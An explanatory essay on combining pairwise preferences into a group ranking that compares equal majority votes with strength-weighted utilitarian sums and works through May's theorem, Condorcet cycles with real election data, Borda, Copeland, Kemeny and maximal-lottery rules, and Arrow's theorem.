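# Combining many people's pairwise preferences into one ranking: equal votes or votes weighted by strength

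## What is being combined, and what are the two ways of combining it?

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one preference for the group. It is a central subject of social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded the field in eighteenth-century France with rival voting systems, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the mid-twentieth century.

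Pivato (2014) finds two radically different approaches at the origins of the study of combining preferences. Condorcet relied on majority voting, which compares options two at a time, gives each person one vote, and favors the option with more votes. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted the group to have whatever brings its members the greatest total benefit, so people who care more about the outcome have more weight.

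### Rankings and pairwise shares

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the framework that most of the field still uses, in which each person contributes a ranking of the options. The options may be candidates, policies, songs or anything else that people can put in order. Each person can compare any two options, and if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c.

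A ranking gives only the order of the options. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) points out that rankings alone do not show whether someone prefers a to b more than she prefers c to d, or whether one person prefers a to b more than another prefers b to a.

The simplest way to summarize many rankings is to compare the options two at a time. The pairwise share of a over b, written P(a over b), is the fraction of people who prefer a to b. The majority margin of a over b is P(a over b) minus P(b over a), which is positive when more people prefer a. An option with a positive margin against every other option is a Condorcet winner.

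These shares contain less information than the rankings they are calculated from. If one person ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every pairwise share is one half. The shares are the same for two people who rank B, A, C and C, A, B, although the compromise is B in the first group and A in the second.

A group may need only a winner, as in an election to a single office, or a full ranking, as when a fund pays for proposals until the money runs out. The Eurovision Song Contest, which Osborne and Rubinstein use as an illustration, also needs a full ranking. Each country submits an ordered list, its top song earns 12 points, the next earns 10, then 8, 7 and so on down to 1, and the totals put all the songs in order. A full ranking shows who won, but knowing that B won doesn't tell us the order of A and C. Pairwise voting sometimes produces neither a winner nor a ranking, because majorities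 can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Five people, three options

Suppose we know each person's utility for each option, in addition to their ranking of the options. A person's utility for an option is a number that measures how good the option is for them, or how good they think it is. Their strength of preference between two options is the difference between their utilities for those options. An option's social utility is the sum of everyone's utilities for it.

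| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Persons 4 and 5 (each) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sum over all five | 18 | 35 | 8 |

Persons 1 to 3 rank the options A, B, C, and persons 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. P(A over B) is therefore 0.6, and A's margin over B is 0.2. A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority ranking is A, B, C.

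Ranking by social utility puts B first, with nearly twice A's total, followed by A and then C. The two methods differ only in how they order A and B. Moving from A to B would take one point from each member of the majority and give ten to each member of the minority.

Now divide every utility of persons 4 and 5 by ten, so that they give A 0, B 1 and C 0.4. No one's ranking changes, and neither does any vote. The sums become 18 for A, 17 for B and 0.8 for C, so A leads on social utility as well. Someone who sees only the votes cannot know which case is the real one: the votes fit both. (Dividing by ten might describe people who care less, or it might merely change the units. To add utilities up at all is to assume that one person's units can stand beside another's.)

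In the original case, the five strengths of preference for A over B are 1, 1, 1, −10 and −10. The median, or middle value, is 1 and the average is −3.4. Majority voting between two options follows the sign of the median, whereas social utility follows the sign of the average, so the methods disagree. When the two strengths of −10 are divided by ten, the list becomes 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The median is still 1 and the average rises to 0.2, so the methods agree. The five-person case was built to make the methods disagree. Pivato shows that agreement is very likely in a large population under certain plausible assumptions about how utilities arise.

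Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, is more cautious. He asks what a planner can learn about utility from a vote when the planner already knows how well people fare under an existing policy, and when everyone's utility is measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. For example, the existing policy might give everyone 0.7, and 60 percent might vote for a proposed replacement.

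- Each supporter must expect more than 0.7 from the proposal, and could expect as much as 1.
- Each opponent must expect less than 0.7, and could expect as little as 0.

The proposal's average utility therefore lies between 0.42 and 0.88. That range includes the existing policy's average of 0.7, and Manski proves that it always does, so we can't tell which policy is better. By his analysis, a planner who wants to keep the worst possible mistake small should adopt the proposal only if its vote share exceeds the existing policy's average. Here the vote share is 60 percent, which is less than 0.7, so the planner keeps the old policy even though a majority prefers the proposal.

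### One formula for both methods

Majority voting and social utility look like different kinds of procedure, but a single formula covers them. Take options a and b. For each person i, subtract the utility of b from the utility of a, put the difference through a function f, and add the results over all persons:

S(a, b) = Σᵢ f(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))

Option a goes above b if S is positive, and b goes above a if S is negative. The function f never decreases as the difference d grows, and swapping the two options only changes its sign, so f(−d) = −f(d).

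If f keeps only the sign of the difference, +1 if the person prefers a and −1 if she prefers b, then S is the number of people for a minus the number for b, which is majority voting. If f keeps the difference itself, f(d) = d, then S is the social utility of a minus the social utility of b. This second version is also a vote with unequal weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, define a voter's stake as the utility difference between her preferred outcome and the other one. They show that total utility is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

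The formula comes from psychology. In 1969 Tversky used it to describe how one person chooses between two options that differ on several dimensions, such as candidates who differ in intelligence and emotional stability. Replacing the dimensions with people turns it into a rule for groups. Tversky noticed that when f is linear, adding up each option's values and comparing the totals gives the same result as comparing the options on each dimension and adding up the comparisons. He also proved that with three or more dimensions, only a linear f rules out circular preferences in every case. Sign-counting is an extreme departure from linearity, but milder departures can also produce circular preferences.

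One of those milder departures describes people who choose noisily. Someone who slightly prefers a to b may still sometimes pick b, through haste or wavering, but someone who strongly prefers a will almost never do so. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this with a logistic curve. The probability that a person picks a over b is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how strongly she prefers a to b and β sets how sharply her choices respond to d. The probability is one half at d = 0, so subtracting one half centres the curve on zero and gives an f of the required kind. S is then positive exactly when the expected share of people who pick a over b exceeds one half.

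With β = 1, the three versions of f give these totals for A against B:

| f(d) | Original utilities | Persons 4 and 5 divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of d | +1 | +1 |
| d | −17 | +1 |
| 1/(1 + e^(−d)) − ½ | −0.31 | +0.23 |

In the original case, persons 1 to 3 each pick A about 73 percent of the time, while persons 4 and 5 practically always pick B. A's expected share of the votes is 44 percent, compared with 60 percent if everyone voted without error. B comes out ahead because the noise makes the count depend partly on how strong each person's preference is.

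How much the strength of preferences affects the result depends on β. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight over the differences that matter, and the result is close to comparing social utilities. When β is large, it is close to counting how many people prefer each option. In this example, A overtakes B when β rises above roughly 1.6. The curve also flattens at both ends, so even at β = 1 a preference of ten points counts hardly more than a preference of five. Without noise, as Gölz and colleagues observe, a vote does not show whether the person cares a great deal or is only breaking a tie.

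### Preferences and judgments about a fact

A person who places A above B may be stating what she wants, or she may be judging a matter of fact, such as which of two bridge designs can bear the heavier load. If the five people are stating what they want, persons 4 and 5 are not mistaken in preferring B, but if all five are judging the bridges, someone must be wrong because they disagree about a fact.

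The usual defence of equal votes on preferences is fairness, since everyone's wishes have the same claim on the group. For judgments the defence is accuracy, and the classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently chooses it with the same probability p, which is above one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the number of voters increases through the odd numbers, and it approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five about 68 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

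The conclusion is too optimistic for most real groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that voters share evidence, teachers and ways of thinking, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. One can allow for this by considering only cases with the same shared evidence. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then the typical voter does worse than a coin toss, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The entry rejects the claim that large groups are almost certain to be right and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to judge better than smaller ones.

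When people are judging a fact, such as which of two bridge designs is stronger, strength of preference has no obvious role. A voter's strong wish that the first design be stronger is no evidence that it is. If some judgments deserve more weight than others, they are the judgments of people who are more often right. When people are expressing preferences instead, expertise doesn't entitle a person's wishes to more weight, and the natural candidate for a weight is how much she stands to gain or lose.

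Many real votes mix preference with judgment, because people often vote for the option they believe will serve them best, and they can be wrong about that. A majority may then be good at finding the option that is better for most people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can object that it also matters how much better or worse each person fares, and anyone who accepts this objection will want the option with the highest sum. Even if Persons 1 to 5 all judged their own interests perfectly, that would not settle the choice between A and B.

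Training AI systems raises the same question. Developers commonly ask many raters which of two answers is better and fit a single score to all their choices. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this practice treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that raters can also disagree because their values differ. In that case, whoever fits the score is combining preferences and has adopted some rule for doing so, knowingly or not.

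## What does an equal vote on every pair have in its favour, and where does it fail?

When a group has only two options, most people regard a simple majority vote as the fair way to choose. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) supports this view by proving that, among rules that use only the direction of each person's preference, majority rule is the only one that meets four modest conditions.

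### May's theorem

Write down 1 for each person who prefers A to B, −1 for each person who prefers B to A, and 0 for anyone who is indifferent. A rule turns this list into a result: 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins, 0 for a tie. May's conditions are these:

- **Decisiveness.** The rule gives exactly one result for every possible list.
- **Equal treatment of persons.** If people exchange votes with one another, the result stays the same.
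- **Equal treatment of options.** If everyone reverses her vote, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If the result is a tie or a win for A, and someone then moves towards A, the new result is a win for A.

Hansen (2009), in a presentation with the same title, sets out the proof. Since it makes no difference who cast which vote, the result depends only on how many people voted each way. Suppose the two sides are equal and the rule picks A. If every vote is reversed, the rule must pick B, but the numbers on each side haven't changed, so it must also still pick A, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a win for B, so equal numbers must give a tie.

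Suppose A leads by one vote. If one of A's supporters became indifferent, the sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. If she then returned to A, positive responsiveness would make A the winner. Repeating this step shows that A also wins with any larger lead, and reversing all the votes shows that B wins whenever B leads.

None of the four conditions is redundant. For each one, Hansen gives a rule that breaks it but keeps the other three. Counting one person's vote twice breaks equal treatment of persons. Requiring A to get more than twice as many votes as B to win breaks equal treatment of options. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because one person changing her mind usually doesn't change the result.

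The coding removed strength of preference before May's rule was applied. In the earlier five-person example, the rule receives the list 1, 1, 1, −1, −1. Suppose a rule instead received the strengths themselves, 1, 1, 1, −10, −10, and followed the sign of their total. It would always give one result, ignore who held which preference, and reverse its result if everyone reversed their preferences. Any movement towards A would break a tie in A's favour. Adding up strengths therefore also meets May's four conditions once the inputs can be any numbers, so leaving strength out needs a separate justification.

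Some weighted votes violate equal treatment of persons. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives the example of stockholders' meetings, where a person's weight depends on how many shares she owns. Weighting votes by strength of preference does not violate equal treatment, because the weight depends on the preference and not on who holds it. If two people exchange preferences, they exchange weights as well, and the total stays the same.

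### The chance of being on the winning side

A second argument for majority rule is based on how often each person can expect to get the decision she prefers. Suppose a person scores 1 point when the group's decision matches her preference and 0 when it doesn't. By the Rae–Taylor theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, majority rule maximises each person's expected score if each is equally likely to prefer either option. The theorem goes back to papers that Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor published in 1969.

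Take five people who form their preferences independently. Under majority rule, a person is on the winning side whenever at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens 69 percent of the time. If a change to the status quo needs four votes out of five, her chance falls to 62.5 percent, and if it needs all five, to 53 percent. The reason is simple. In every single vote, majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side, so no rule can satisfy more people on average, and when everyone's situation is alike the average chance is also each person's chance. (A dictator does better for himself, since he always wins. The other four then win half the time, and the average over the five is only 60 percent.)

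Majority rule gives everyone the same chance of getting their way when people vote independently. If three of the five always vote together, they win every time, while the other two do no better than a coin toss. Majority rule still satisfies the most people, but these unequal chances are how the problem of lasting minorities begins.

The scoring also assumes that every win is worth the same to everyone, but the argument for equal votes doesn't need an assumption that strong. Even if stakes differ a great deal from person to person, the larger side is still the better bet for anyone who can see only the votes, as long as the stakes are unrelated to which side people take. The argument fails when the smaller side systematically has more to lose, like the two people who stood to lose ten points each.

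### The intensity objection

The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this difficulty in 1956. He wrote that someone might find majority rule reasonable when both sides feel about equally strongly, but intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a minority almost as large very strongly prefers the other. He doubted that anyone would defend the rule in every situation.

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote Dahl's remark and illustrate the problem with two married couples deciding what to do after dinner. The four can play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music, or sit and chat. Three of them don't much care. Mr. Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and cares enormously that they stay in and talk. If the other three all prefer bridge, bridge wins under equal votes. According to Kendall and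 Carey, some theorists find it easy to say that Smith ought to have his way.

Equal votes spare a group from having to compare how strongly its members feel. The group needs to know only which option each person prefers, and nobody has to establish that Smith's tiredness outweighs three mild wishes for a card game. But friends make such comparisons constantly, and this one looks easy. Kendall and Carey think politics is harder. Pollsters ask people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly", but Kendall and Carey consider it highly doubtful that the answers measure intensity in a form that a political system could use. That is a good reason to distrust a particular measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore strength where it is obvious. If a group knows that three of its members are nearly indifferent and still counts their votes in full, it is ignoring something it knows.

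Equal votes also prevent people from exaggerating their preferences. In the five-person example, the strengths of preference for A over B add up to −17, so B wins. If one member of the majority reports a strength of 19 instead of 1, the total becomes +1 and A wins. When everyone has a single vote, the most she can do for A is vote for it, which is also her honest choice. (With three or more options, ranked ballots can reward dishonesty too.) But equal votes also give no extra weight to someone who truly does care ten times as much.

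Strength of preference can still affect the outcome when every ballot counts equally. Seth Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) describes a model in which candidates judge how much voters care from actions that take time or money, such as emails, personal contacts and campaign contributions. Candidates who want only to win votes will then sometimes side with an intense minority against a less committed majority. This partly answers the objection that equal votes ignore strength, but it brings back the problem of comparing strength between people, since a large contribution may reflect wealth as much as feeling.

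The defence of equal votes that depends least on practical difficulties is that they give people equal standing. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a democratic assembly realises public equality by giving each person an equal say, and that this has value apart from the decisions it produces. Everyone can check that each ballot counted once, whereas nobody can check in the same way that a stranger's vote was weighted in exact proportion to the strength of their feeling. So under equal votes, even when Smith loses, he can see that the others did not treat him as a lesser member of the group.

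People who favour adding up strengths also believe in a kind of equality, in which a given gain counts the same whoever receives it. And an equal say does not by itself lead to majority rule. Drawing one ballot at random and following it would give every person the same chance of deciding, and would let a minority of 40 percent win 40 percent of the time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that formal equality under majority rule fails to capture the unequal power of people in persistent minorities. Visible equality is a real advantage of equal votes, but it has to be weighed against the losses of people like Smith.

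Another reply is that such losses would be unfair but don't happen. Kendall and Carey cite the political theorist Henry Mayo, who conceded in 1960 that, in such artificial terms, it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm 50 percent plus one to overrule a passionate 50 percent minus one. By their account, he thought this would not happen, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. His claim is about how often such losses occur, so it doesn't answer the objection for people in those minorities.

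Dahl, by contrast, held that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the intensity problem, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Preface to democratic theory*. He denied that either judicial review or the equal representation of states in the US Senate did so. A small state has two senators however much its people care about a question, so its extra weight depends on geography rather than strength of feeling. In Dahl's view, a broad agreement on values is what protects minorities, because it removes the worst options before anyone votes.

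Kendall and Carey reject the idea that intense preferences should win merely because they are intense. They also ask which choice at the dinner party would best preserve good relations, given that Smith will only grudgingly accept anything other than conversation. A majority that needs the minority's cooperation therefore has a selfish reason to consider the minority's feelings. But Kendall and Carey think it asks too much of ordinary voters to predict, at an election, how willing the losers will be to cooperate afterwards.

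Strength can also affect the result of an equal vote directly if people vote on packages of proposals. In Miller's example, three voters consider two proposals, say a library extension and a bus line. Voter 1 wants both. Voter 2 wants the library extension but cares more about stopping the bus line. Voter 3 wants the bus line but cares more about stopping the library extension. If they vote on each proposal separately, both pass by 2 to 1. If they choose between building both and building neither, voters 2 and 3, whom Miller calls a "coalition of minorities", choose neither and outvote voter 1.

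Voters 2 and 3 each compared the two issues in their own minds, so nobody had to compare one voter's feelings with the other's. For the same reason, the vote doesn't show whether voter 2 cares much about either proposal. The packages also create a new problem, a cycle in which "both" beats "library only", which beats "bus line only", which beats "neither", which beats "both", each time by 2 to 1.

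### A majority cycle with three people

The smallest majority cycle needs only three people and three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each 2-to-1 majority is a different pair of people, so the group's preferences can form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever option the group picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it.

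If they hold the votes one after another, whoever sets the order chooses the result, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins and then loses to B.

May's theorem does not help here because it covers only two options. May thought that a group's choices on pairs could be combined into a choice from a longer list. Hansen reports that Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise choices already form a consistent order. Arrow added that with more than two options many rules meet May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and adding up points for rank positions. Further conditions can narrow the set of rules. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority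 Rule*, defend majority rule using five conditions, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two.

Adding up utilities avoids cycles. A group that wants a full ranking from equal votes needs another rule to break any cycles.

### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that any pattern of majority results is possible even when every person's ranking is consistent. For any list of options and any choice of winner in each pair, there is a set of people with consistent rankings whose majority votes produce exactly those winners.

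His proof, as Miller explains it, builds the group two people at a time. For A to beat B among four options, one person ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, which gives A a margin of two votes. They disagree on every other pair, so their other votes cancel out. Adding two such voters for each remaining pair of options produces all the required results.

For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe uses six people, two for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. This is the three-person example doubled. In general the recipe takes m(m − 1) people for m options, or 90 people for ten options. Richard Stearns later showed that m + 2 are always enough, so 12 people who each hold a sensible ranking can produce any pattern among the 45 pairs of ten options.

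### How often do cycles occur?

McGarvey's theorem shows that cycles are possible but not how likely they are. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, three people ranking three options will produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proportion rises with the number of people and of options, so on this assumption cycles should be common in large electorates. But people don't form political opinions at random, and small departures from the assumption can make cycles much rarer.

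Real ballots bear this out. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices, 2004–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls of the Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

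Both American cases are true cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The smallest margin in each cycle was narrow enough that a few dozen voters could have broken the cycle.

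Most countries don't collect ranked ballots at national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a survey that asks voters after an election to rate parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They converted the ratings into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents each. A cycle left no winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The cycle in Peru disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those far from winning, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099 sets.

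These results concern national opinion, as if each country were a single district. The conversion places any party a respondent left unrated below all the parties she rated. When Barbaro and Kurella instead filled in each missing rating with that party's median, cycles were just as rare. They also drew 10,000 random resamples of each survey to check whether a slightly different set of respondents would have produced a cycle, and in the great majority of elections no resample contained one. They list two elections from earlier research that probably did contain a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016.

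The way people form their political preferences explains this. If parties can be placed on a line from left to right, and each voter likes parties less the further they are from that voter's favourite, cycles cannot occur, as the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. In the three-person cycle above, each option is somebody's last choice, but on a left–right line nobody ranks the middle one of three last. Not all real voters fit this pattern, but cycles can be avoided even if some don't. In the Dutch survey of 2017, about 80 percent of respondents fitted it for the three leading parties.

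That election also shows that a cycle can be unlikely even when results are close. The conservative VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368 among the respondents, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. If both leads had flipped, there would have been a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents pushed both results in that direction, by ranking GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66.

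By contrast, anyone can set up an online poll on any subject, and the online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. Small polls often produce ties, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Larger polls have a Condorcet winner much more often. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites a 2024 analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the service, in which 83 percent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 percent of those with at least 300.

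*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives figures that distinguish ties from cycles in a varied collection that includes Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. A Condorcet winner existed in 86 percent of the cases, and another 8 percent had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to some other, which requires a cycle. Among the city rankings, the share of cases in which every option lost to some other was 35 percent.

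## How do equal votes yield a full ranking when majorities form a cycle?

When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every ranking of the three options contradicts at least one majority. A group that needs a full ranking must therefore choose which majority to overrule. Four well-known rules start from equal votes on pairs but use them differently and can give different results.

### Four ways of using the pairwise votes

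Copeland's rule ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the five-person example, people 1 to 3 rank the options A, B, C and people 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so the ranking is A, B, C. Under this rule, a win by one vote counts as much as a unanimous win.

Borda's rule takes the size of each win into account. An option's Borda score is its average share of the vote in pairwise comparisons with the other options. A has 60 percent support against B and 60 percent against C, for an average of 60 percent. B has 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. C averages 20 percent, so the ranking is B, A, C.

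The more familiar way to calculate this is with points. Each person gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last, so B gets 7, A gets 6 and C gets 2. The order is the same because a person's points for an option equal the number of options she ranks below it.

Kemeny's rule looks at whole rankings. For each possible ranking, it counts how many times someone disagrees with the order of a pair. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, give the standard name for the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, the Kendall–Tau distance. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's rankings. Five people with three pairs each have 15 preferences, and the possible rankings contradict this many of them:

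| Ranking | Over A and B | Over A and C | Over B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule therefore gives A, B, C, and Borda's ranking comes a close second.

The fourth rule, the maximal lottery, picks an option at random. Its probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the margin of that vote. A player who picks options with these probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes the lottery as the equilibrium of this "margin game". In the five-person example, A beats every other option, so a player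 should always name A, and the lottery gives A a probability of 1. The lottery produces probabilities, not a ranking. To get a ranking, the group could draw an option for first place, remove it, and repeat the procedure with the rest, which here gives A, B, C.

Three of the four rules put A first, and they will do the same for any Condorcet winner. Such an option wins all its contests, so Copeland's rule puts it first. Under Kemeny's rule, moving it to the top of a ranking always reduces the number of disagreements, because a majority prefers it to each option it passes. The exception is Borda's rule, which puts B first in this example because B's unanimous win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A.

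### A cycle among four budgets

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, imagine 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between education, transport, health and the military. Four parties each propose a budget, and the delegates rank the proposals like this:

| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
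| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. A and C each beat D by 80, but D beats B by 10. Every proposal loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Under Copeland's rule, A and C tie with two wins each, and B and D tie with one each. Borda's rule, with three points for a first place, gives A 205 points, C 190, B 130 and D 75.

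Under Kemeny's rule, the smallest change that removes every cycle is to overrule B's majority of 10 over C, which gives the ranking C, A, D, B. Overruling C's win over A instead would leave a different cycle, in which B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Overruling D's win over B would leave the original cycle in place.

In the margin game, nobody should name D, because naming A does better whatever the opponent names. The lottery therefore picks only A, B or C, with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Against an opponent who names A, it loses 40 when it picks B and gains 10 when it picks C, so it breaks even if 10p(C) = 40p(B). Against an opponent who names B, it breaks even if 40p(A) = 10p(C). C must be four times as likely as either A or B, so the probabilities are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

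| Rule | Five people | 100 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B, C | A and C tied, then B and D tied |
| Borda | B, A, C | A, C, B, D |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | C, A, D, B |
| Maximal lottery | A for certain | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |

Because money can be divided, the delegates can mix the three budgets in proportion to the lottery's probabilities instead of drawing lots. The mix gives 25 percent to education, 26.7 percent to transport, 30 percent to health and 18.3 percent to the military. A group electing a president can't mix candidates. If it used this lottery, it would have a one-in-six chance of electing B, although 70 of the 100 voters prefer A to B.

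All four rules give each person the same influence, so we can't choose between them on that basis. Berker and colleagues suggest splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each rule to both halves, and using the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. This favours rules that depend little on who happened to vote. But a rule can give consistent rankings and still be bad. A rule that always returned the same ranking, whatever the votes, would score perfectly. Berker and colleagues exclude it by considering only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike.

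### Adding a copy of an option

Without C, A would beat B by 3 to 2 in the five-person example, under Borda's rule and the others. If C is then added and all five people rank it directly below B, B's Borda score becomes 7 and A's becomes 6, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same rankings, with colours as the options, to show that Borda's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

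Adding C helps B because persons 4 and 5 put C between B and A, so each of them now gives B two points more than A. Persons 1 to 3 put C below both, so each still gives A only one point more than B. People who want B to win therefore have a reason to propose a slightly worse version of B.

Copies can also affect Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, but if there is a Condorcet winner, first place stays with it or goes to one of its copies. When the majorities form a cycle, a copy can change the winner. For example, without proposal D, the 100 delegates' votes give a tie under Kemeny's rule between the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B, because each overrules a single majority of 10. If a copy of A is added and everyone ranks it directly below A, the ranking that starts with A must overrule C's wins over both A and the copy. The ranking that starts with C still overrules only B's win over C, so C becomes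 the winner.

Maximal lotteries avoid this problem. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) treat options as copies if they are next to each other in everyone's ranking. They require that adding copies of one option leave the probabilities of all the others unchanged, a condition that goes back to Nicolaus Tideman in 1987. They also require that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate choose it too.

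Borda's rule passes the merging test but fails the copies test, and ranked pairs does the opposite. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Brandl and Brandt prove that, given a few mild technical conditions, every rule that doesn't use chance fails at least one of the two tests. Maximal lotteries pass both, and they are the only rule that passes the merging test together with a stronger version of the copies test. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice (2015)* contains the original version of this result and presents it as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

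### Arrow's theorem

Each of the rules so far has some defect. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule could have met all of these five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
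- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers a to b, the group ranks a above b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a and b.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference always becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition. Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always return a ranking, but they fail independence.

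The proof starts with groups that can force a result. A group is decisive on a pair of options, a and b, if a is ranked above b whenever all its members prefer a to b, even if everyone else disagrees. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive on every pair.

A group that is decisive on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for A over B, its members rank the options A, B, C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. In the combined ranking, A must be above B because the group is decisive, and B must be above C because everyone prefers B to C, so A must be above C. The people outside the group could rank A and C either way, and by independence the result for A and C depends only on how people rank those two. The group is therefore decisive for A over C. Similar steps extend this to every other pair.

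Next, divide a decisive group into two parts and give people the rankings that make up a majority cycle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part one | A | B | C |
| Part two | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so the result has B above C. If it also has A above C, it agrees with part one against everyone else on that pair, so part one is decisive by itself. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, which puts B above A. Only part two prefers B to A, so part two is decisive by itself. In both cases a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument on that group eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

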